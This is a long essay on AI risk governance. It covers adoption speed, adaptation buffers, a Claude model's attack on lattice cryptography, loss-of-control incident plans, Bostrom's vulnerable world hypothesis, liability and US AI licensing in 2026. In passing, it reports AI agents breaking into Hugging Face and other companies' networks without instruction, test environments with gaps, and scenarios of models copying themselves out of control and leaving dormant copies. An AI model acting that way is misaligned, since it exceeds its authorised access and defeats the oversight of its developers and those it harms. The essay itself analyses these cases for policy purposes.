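Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes inventing a method from adopting it, which requires organisations to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

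Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions depended partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The figures on working hours are old for this field, but the general point is sound for harms that come from organisations using AI, such as lost jobs or bad medical advice. It doesn't hold for deliberate attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse relies instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on building resilience.

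Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. Programs called fuzzers find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. But defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools made software safer overall. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions have been painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

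The weak point in this argument is that most defenders are organisations. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI tool may take just as long to adopt a defensive one, so the slowness that protects its staff from sudden change also leaves it open to attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, and expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. In their view, governments have done so little about it because resilience requires legislation, money, early warnings and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government isn't good at these things.

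They see more opportunities for defence in biology. AI may supply information, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can act now to make these harder to obtain, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

### When dangers arrive faster than rules

Nielsen worries that AI could find new dangers at the speed of research while defences improve "at the speed of institutional change, not technological change". A superintelligence might find new dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people found the ones known today. Nielsen has considerable faith in people's ability to solve problems as they arise, but only in a world without superintelligence.

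His example of a successful defence is fire safety. By 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on measures such as better materials, inspections and alarms, rather than trying to make matches safe. But people built this resilience while fire remained much the same hazard, and a society that met a new hazard of that size every year could not afford to repeat the effort each time.

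Restrictions on the tool itself may not last long either. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that retrained an openly available language model for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

David Manheim, a researcher on risk and policy, makes a related point in a reply to Toner's essay on dynamism. He agrees with Toner that societies learn by experiment and competition, but argues that people can learn to cooperate only if the rules of the game stay the same for long enough. If the payoffs keep changing, people can't tell whether they are still playing the same game.

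Game theory gives a simple version of this. Suppose two AI companies decide each quarter whether to share reports of their security failures. Each gains 3 units a quarter if both share and 1 if neither does. A company that keeps its own reports secret while the other shares gains 5, but the other then stops sharing for good. If *d* is the chance that the arrangement survives into the next quarter, sharing pays when

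3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*),

which is true when *d* is at least one half. If new technology is likely to make the arrangement obsolete within a few months, each company does better to take its 5 units now.

Manheim also compares technological change to evolution. Most mutations are harmful, but a species benefits from mutation as long as selection has time to remove the bad ones, and the best mutation rate is lower for more complex organisms. He doesn't object to building houses and power lines faster, because their effects are largely predictable. He is concerned about technologies that change many things at once, and he thinks societies should make an active, collective choice about whether to build AI that is smarter than people. He doesn't say how fast is too fast, but his argument implies that even people who favour trial and error need some limit on speed.

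### Using the time before a capability spreads

In a 2025 essay, Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the interval between the first appearance of an AI capability and its wide availability. The first developer to reach a capability usually spends a great deal on it, but then the cost falls and others catch up. Toner thinks governments should treat this spread as more or less inevitable and use the interval to prepare.

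If the defenders in the cyberattack example started work eight weeks before the attack began to spread, they would have only two weeks of work left when it did, and the attack would reach 400 organisations instead of 102,000. But somebody has to notice the new capability at the most advanced companies and tell the people who need to prepare, and those people have to use the time.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of those the public can use, because developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and sell access to many other models. That may be enough time to fix a web browser, but not to re-equip a power grid.

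Meanwhile, AI capabilities keep growing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In its November report, it estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two, and two years is a short time in which to pass a law and start enforcing it.

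These measurements may exaggerate how quickly AI is becoming useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. Real work was messier than the tests, and the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Both findings are good reasons to doubt forecasts about the whole economy, but they are less reassuring about security, because hackers work mostly with code and can easily check whether a break-in has succeeded.

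The interval also starts before the public can see it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) The evidence included three internal models stronger than any the public had seen. Defenders who first hear about such a model on the day of its release have already lost some of their time to prepare.

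In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone central control. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps that reduce infection, faster vaccines, and software with mathematically proven security. In principle, this plan suits both critics and supporters of precaution, because it speeds up innovation and prepares for dangers that nobody has yet seen.

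Developing defensive technology requires money from governments or donors, because nobody can charge everyone who benefits from cleaner air or safer software. It also requires telling defensive technologies from offensive ones, which is often hard. Nielsen points out that researchers designing a virus for gene therapy must learn how it can evade the immune system, which someone designing a weapon would also want to know. Buterin himself doubted that defence would always be ready in time. In 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

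### A test case in cryptography

In November 2026, an internal Claude model found a new way to attack a kind of mathematics that governments are counting on to keep secrets. The response is unusually well documented, and preparations had begun long before the discovery.

Much of today's encryption, including the widely used RSA system, relies on problems such as factoring very large numbers, which a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. No such machine exists yet, and the largest number that a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). But spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one does. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore opened a competition in 2016 for "post-quantum" replacements. Cloudflare's *NIST's first post-quantum standards* (2024) recounts that cryptographers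 submitted 82 candidates to the first round and that NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The lattices they use have extra structure that makes the two standards efficient but may give attackers something to exploit.

Claude's attack exploits this structure. Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group concluded that the attack would need a large quantum computer and, at the sizes in use, vastly more computation than the best known attacks.

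A method can be a major advance in theory and still be useless in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*^(log₂ *n*). At size 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁶⁴. But the new attack's step count grows so much more slowly that it is faster at sizes above about 1,100. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The reviewers used AI models to improve the attack and calculate how much computation it needs, so AI helped to assess the problem as well as find it. They expect further improvements soon, but don't know whether any will threaten the standards.

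| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Anthropic's model found the attack before anyone could use it | Unknown |
| Agreement | Cryptographers saw the results on 16 November, and NIST gave its verdict on 3 December | 17 days |
| Building a remedy | NIST's competition produced the first standards | 8 years |
| Adoption | US agencies must replace the encryption in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and in the rest by 2035 | 6 to 11 years after the standards |

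The experts reached a verdict quickly. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. CIRG also advised organisations to continue the move, because far smaller quantum computers could break the older systems. It recommended combining two encryption schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a scheme quickly. It asked NIST to standardise a wider range of schemes, even if some are less efficient. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Buterin also called for alternative building blocks "at least as a backup".

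The public discussion went less smoothly. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recalls that Nature published a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough, four days before anyone outside a small circle could read the papers. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. The rumours did little lasting damage because the attack was impractical. If the attack had been practical, criminals could have learned from the rumours where to look before the fix was ready.

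A second warning came two days after the papers. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not say which systems were affected. Britain's NCSC has since said that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's lattice results. The American agencies want to strengthen the country's systems before such AI becomes widely available, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Their plan is an example of Toner's buffer in practice. NIST plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring the old encryption but has not given dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

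Responding quickly also carries risk. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised that the National Security Agency's advice was so urgent, because all the new algorithms are relatively young. Combining old and new schemes, as CIRG suggests, reduces this risk.

Adoption is by far the slowest remaining stage. It went quickly where a few companies could switch many users at once. By late October 2025, just over a year after NIST published its standards, most of the human traffic through Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption. But many other applications and devices come with their own encryption, and organisations have to update them separately, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

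The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for judging whether people are switching to new encryption in time. If data must stay secret for *x* years and the switch takes *y* years, they are already too late if a code-breaking computer will exist in fewer than *x* + *y* years. For example, if the switch takes four more years and the data must stay secret for ten, the old encryption has to hold for 14 years. In a 2023 survey that Cloudflare cites, more than a quarter of the experts thought such a computer was more likely than not within ten years. Installing better encryption afterwards can't repair the damage, because spies will already have the messages.

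Defenders had nearly every advantage in this case. They had foreseen the quantum threat decades earlier, replacements were ready, and the company that found the new attack disclosed it. If an AI system instead found a practical attack on RSA that worked on ordinary computers, and criminals found it too, agreement in 17 days would help little because replacing RSA would still take years.

### Plans for when prevention fails

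Several proposals from 2026 are meant to speed up the response by preparing parts of it in advance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and barely cover how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together after one. As a result, these groups would be discussing a joint response for the first time during a crisis.

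Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to possible disasters. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. Each company, cloud provider and agency would then file a plan setting out what evidence would make it act, what it would do and with what resources. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. The scheme could shorten the agreement stage considerably. But Mengesha says few companies would volunteer, because everyone benefits from better preparation while the company that prepares bears the cost and gives up some freedom to decide later.

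The nuclear industry and public health services developed their emergency procedures over decades, often after disasters. Mengesha thinks AI governance has to build the same capacity before the disasters that usually prompt it. This is the hardest condition to meet, since governments have seldom built such capacity in advance for any technology.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the rules that regulators imposed on banks after the 2008 crisis to propose safeguards for AI that companies use internally, where the most alarming failures of 2026 began. Staff and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to teams with plans ready for cyberattacks, biological threats, stolen models or a loss of control. This could shorten delays like the roughly two months it took Google to learn that Gemini had broken into other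 companies' networks.

Mehta also wants safety buffers that grow with the danger, as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. One measure of the danger is

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A high score would bring stricter isolation, more audits and slower deployment, and the requirements would tighten whenever capabilities across the industry rose unusually fast. A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. A hundred hours by an independent team with full access to the model would count as 100, but the same team using only the public interface would get credit for 20.

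Mehta calls these weights placeholders. The first formula would score a very capable model in a sealed test environment as almost harmless, because its reach is nearly zero, but in 2026 several such environments turned out to have gaps. Mehta proposes setting a minimum reach for powerful models, but the right minimum depends on how likely they are to get out, which is what regulators most need to know and can't yet measure. The scheme also has nobody to run it, because the two American agencies Mehta suggests have no power to require reports of AI incidents or to enforce a response.

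Preparing for an AI system that is already out of control is harder. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the work into detection, verification, response and recovery, and finds that researchers have written very little about anything after prevention. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to each other in an escalating loop, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers. Financial markets already use them, and regulators added more after the "flash crash" of 2010, when prices collapsed within minutes. A deliberate adversary would adapt, so officials would have to be ready to escalate from closer monitoring to shutting down networks, data centres and, in the worst case, electricity supplies. They would also have to remove the threat before turning anything back on, since the system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines.

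Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, although a fast-moving system could do its damage during those stages, and acknowledges that some losses of control might happen faster than people can make decisions. The plan also depends on preparations that have little to do with AI, such as stores of food and medicine and backup electricity, because officials will hesitate to cut the power if hospitals and food suppliers can't cope without it. No emergency plan would help if an AI system had already taken control that people couldn't regain. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes building physical limits in advance, such as power station shutdown switches that only people can operate. Building them is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, and it has to be finished before anyone knows whether the limits are needed.

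## Whether governments can control a technology in advance

A government that orders shutdown switches before anyone has needed them is acting on very little evidence, but if it waits for better evidence, the technology may have spread too far to change. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England and described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily early on, but they don't yet know what to change. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

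Collingridge gave the example of the car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Later governments knew about crashes and smog, but by then people had moved to suburbs where they could hardly live without a car.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has a 20% chance of choosing the right rule in a technology's first year, 60% in its fifth and 95% in its tenth. The right rule would prevent all of the harm if it came in the first year, 60% if it came in the fifth and 10% if it came in the tenth. On average, acting in the first year would prevent 20% of the harm, acting in the fifth 36% and acting in the tenth 9.5%. The fifth year is the best of the three, but most of the harm would still happen. If people had kept the technology flexible enough for the right rule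 to prevent 60% of the harm even in the tenth year, waiting until then would prevent 57% on average.

Collingridge therefore thought that governments should focus less on forecasting and more on keeping technologies easy to correct. The adaptive speed limits in the economists' models serve the same purpose. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, warns that governments may be tempted to put off acting when they are uncertain, although delay is risky too. Collingridge's advice also assumes that people will have time to correct a harmful technology after it appears, which may not be true of some inventions.

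### The bomb anyone could make

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed researchers would have tried to work out why, and some would have succeeded. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, many cities lie in ruins and the police may execute people on the spot for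 possessing forbidden materials.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every serious crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

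Most of the obvious defences work only against some of these inventions. Secrecy fails once other scientists make the same discovery. Controls on materials fail if the materials are as common as glass. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom concludes that only two changes would give general protection: policing that stops people before they act, and a global authority that can make every state comply.

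The policing would have to be almost perfect. If nothing can deter one person in a million, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. A police force that stopped 99% of them would miss 80, each of whom might destroy a city. As an example of what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

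He doesn't recommend building it, all things considered. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor. He also describes narrower measures that would help with some dangers. These include background checks for staff in certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

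### Who guards against the guardian

Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a worldwide surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, apart from its effect on people's freedom. States caused the man-made disasters that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's.

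A government with Bostrom's mandate would have to stay in power to fulfil it. Tabarrok expects it to crush dissent and to suppress any invention, dangerous or not, that might enrich its rivals. It would want nuclear weapons and other destructive technologies for itself. It would also run an AI system that watched everyone on Earth and could send armed police to arrest them, which is close to what many people who worry about AI are trying to avoid. It might also neglect its task. Most existing states spend billions subsidising fossil fuels, though they have the power to stop.

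Both sides are comparing one catastrophic risk with another. Suppose dangerous inventions carry a 10% chance of devastation over the next century, and a world police force would prevent nine-tenths of it. The police force would reduce total risk only if its own chance of causing devastation was below about 9%. If the inventions carried a 50% chance, the limit would rise to about 47%. Nobody knows how likely the inventions are to cause devastation, and no government has ever held enough power for long enough to show how likely a world police force would be to cause it. History supports Tabarrok's view of what states do with power over their own people, but someone who was sure that a black ball was coming might accept even a very dangerous government.

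Tabarrok would rely on antidotes instead, such as better vaccines against engineered diseases, and thinks faster progress would make them more likely to arrive in time. If inventions appear one at a time in random order, a dangerous one comes before its antidote half the time. If they appear ten at a time from a stock of 100, the two have a one-in-11 chance of arriving together, and the dangerous one comes first about 45% of the time. That is a small gain from a tenfold increase, and it depends on the antidote working as soon as somebody invents it. But a virus can spread from a single release, while a vaccine has to reach most of the population. Faster progress helps more if people can survive for a while without the antidote, because it shortens the wait.

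Toner sees a similar danger in plans for AI. Nearly all the "theories of victory" she has heard involve a single project building human-level AI first, usually with no plan yet for what happens afterwards. People in AI safety have since become more concerned about "stable totalitarianism", in which rulers use AI to keep power permanently. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher from outside that community, takes the potential power of advanced AI seriously but considers centralised power a worse danger than a misaligned superintelligence.

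These are strong objections to a world police force and a monopoly on AI, but they don't rule out narrower controls. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons and that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could reduce the danger.

### Why AI may be harder to contain than uranium

In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan try to define how much control is too much by listing three features that each make a government intervention more "extraordinary". It may restrict people because of harm that the government expects but nobody has yet demonstrated. It may burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals could misuse. It may bypass ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They don't think such measures are always wrong, but they want a stronger justification the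 more of these features a measure has.

The feature about responsibility applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no criminal customer had told them to, so a restriction on OpenAI would have applied to the company whose system caused the harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticize nonproliferation. Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but they have been at least partly enforceable because nobody can make a bomb without a material that is very hard to obtain. By contrast, the basic techniques for building AI are widely known, and rival states can match the leading systems within months. Kapoor and Narayanan call a policy that relies on a single chokepoint "brittle", because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. The damage would be worse if society had neglected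 its other defences.

Suppose a model that can help design a weapon costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls tenfold each year. A treaty covering every project above $50 million would apply to such models this year and next, but not the year after, when they would cost $10 million. Governments could lower the limit, but their inspectors would then have to watch many more projects.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities from the public would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models, then on paid access to other models, and eventually on which research people may publish. They point to the American government's attempt to control encryption software, in which it restricted exports and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. The government eventually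 gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans have sometimes accepted more government power over a new technology, as they did when terrorists began using dynamite.

AI does have a physical bottleneck of a kind, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that hold them are large and use a great deal of electricity. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a modest intervention, but a weak way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since it does not restrict open models or paid access. The controls can also be evaded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted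 chips to China.

A control can also stop the wrong people. Tabarrok gives the example of using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make both reactor fuel and bombs cheaper to produce. An international ban would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want the fuel, but would probably do much less to stop North Korea.

### Where restraint has held

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors could check compliance because enrichment plants need unusual equipment and leave physical traces. Many countries also had less need for a bomb because an ally with nuclear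 weapons had promised to defend them. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The controls greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it, and that may be the most anyone could expect from controls on AI.

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs and other gases that damage the ozone layer, has worked better. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them expected to sell substitutes. Member countries restricted trade in the gases with non-members, so a country gained little by staying out. From 1991 richer members helped poorer ones pay for the switch to substitutes, and eventually every country joined. Scientists detected cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been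 rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

The restraint on mirror-image bacteria is newer and relies only on persuasion. Living things build proteins from "left-handed" molecules and DNA from "right-handed" ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might infect people, animals and plants almost everywhere. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for the attempt. Several of the scientists stopped their own work towards mirror cells.

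This was relatively easy to give up, because the bacteria were probably at least a decade away, few laboratories had the skills to make them, and chemists could still study single mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The R Street Institute (2023), in a study of proposals for global control of AI, similarly emphasises the role of professional bodies in developing ethical norms. But such norms haven't yet been properly tested with mirror life, because nobody can build it.

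AI developers would give up far more. Advanced AI has no substitute, as CFCs did, and several governments think their security depends on it. Inspectors could probably find the largest training projects by looking for data centres, as they look for enrichment plants. Finding a stolen or downloaded copy of a model would be much harder, because a copy does not show up in air samples and can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train the original. An agreement to limit the largest training projects is therefore more plausible than one to stop existing models from spreading. The difficulty of finding copies also supports Toner's exception for the open release of the most advanced models.

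### Making companies pay afterwards

A government that can't judge a technology in advance can still make companies pay for the damage the technology does. Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, which usually knows its product better than any official. If the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has good reason to prevent that harm.

The economist Steven Shavell set out in 1984 when liability works and when it fails. It works badly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, because the company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage, and could halve the risk by spending $50 million. The precaution would spare society $500 million in damage on average. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so halving the risk is worth only $5 million to it, and it won't pay for the precaution.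 A company with more than $100 billion in assets would pay for it. Compulsory insurance can help, as long as insurers can cover the loss.

Shavell also thought liability would fail when companies could expect to escape lawsuits, as the makers of leaded petrol could while nobody was measuring the harm. But he thought it had an advantage over regulation when companies understood the risks much better than officials did. AI companies know more about their systems than regulators do, but they could also cause more damage than they could pay for. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports using both for AI, with rules in advance for the largest dangers and liability for the rest. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) likewise argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the full cost of the harm they cause, and that competition adds to the pressure to neglect safety.

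Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts make companies pay for the catastrophes they risk but don't cause. When an AI system does limited harm that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If the fault behind a $1 million accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the company would owe another $100 million. The company would therefore pay while it still has the money. But the proposal works only if dangerous systems have small accidents first, and a court would have to find a way to estimate the chance of disaster.

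American officials have begun to apply existing law to AI after harm has occurred. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A White House task force is also considering how existing liability laws might apply to them.

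### From safety plans to permission

Lawmakers have proposed rules for AI that range from responding after harm occurs to approving each model in advance. This is how the main American measures stood at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What somebody has to show | Who has to show it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | The developer | Before release, though lawsuits would mostly follow harm |
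| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety plan, and that the developer follows it | The developer | Before release and after serious incidents |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, with its details secret | Nothing by law; in practice, how well a model can hack | The government, by testing models that developers submit | Before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government, in court | Before it can block a model |
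| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | No binding federal safety standard | Independent organisations that evaluate models | As the new regulator's evaluation rules require |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | That a model qualifies for approval | The developer, with independent evaluation | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | That a model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Before release or internal use |

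SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Myrow (2024) reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* that developers would have had to test them for dangers such as attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons. If someone then used a model to harm people, the state attorney general could have sued the developer. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor formerly at Google, objected that nobody making such a general technology could know what the law required of them. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, supported the bill.

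Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) criticised the bill on Wildavsky's grounds, arguing that a government committee can't choose the right safety measures because people have to discover them as AI develops. But the bill let each developer write its own safety plan. Ng's complaint that it said too little therefore applies more than AEI's objection, which would be a good one against a detailed list of required measures.

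A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires less. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and normally tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the company doesn't need permission to release a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around laws that require companies to publish and follow safety plans. Such laws help outsiders learn about mistakes, but they don't let a government stop a company that openly plans to take a large risk.

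### The licence that officially doesn't exist

In the spring of 2026, before any federal law required it, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", Just Security reports. President Trump cancelled the signing of a draft order in May because he worried that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The order he signed on 2 June expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit unreleased models, according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026).

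Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

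The withdrawal was precautionary and the executive acted alone, two of the features Kapoor and Narayanan call extraordinary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that Amazon's report of a way around a model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, and that the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. The legal basis also looks doubtful. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Commerce Department itself has said merely giving foreigners potential access to controlled information does not count as releasing it. The administration had also abolished the export category that would have covered a model's weights.

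The government finished the voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or what a developer must show. Even for people who want prior approval, this is a poor form of it, because developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

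Such secrecy makes concentrated power a worry under ordinary governments, as well as under Bostrom's world government. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". The institute warns that any administration could use these powers against a company whose models it considers politically biased. A statute could reduce this danger by setting a public standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. American courts might require such protections anyway if they treat AI models or their output as speech.

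The White House has also tried voluntary promises. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord agreeing to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". He also called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. The task force has since given the companies until 31 December to hire their outside auditors.

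### How imminent a catastrophe has to be

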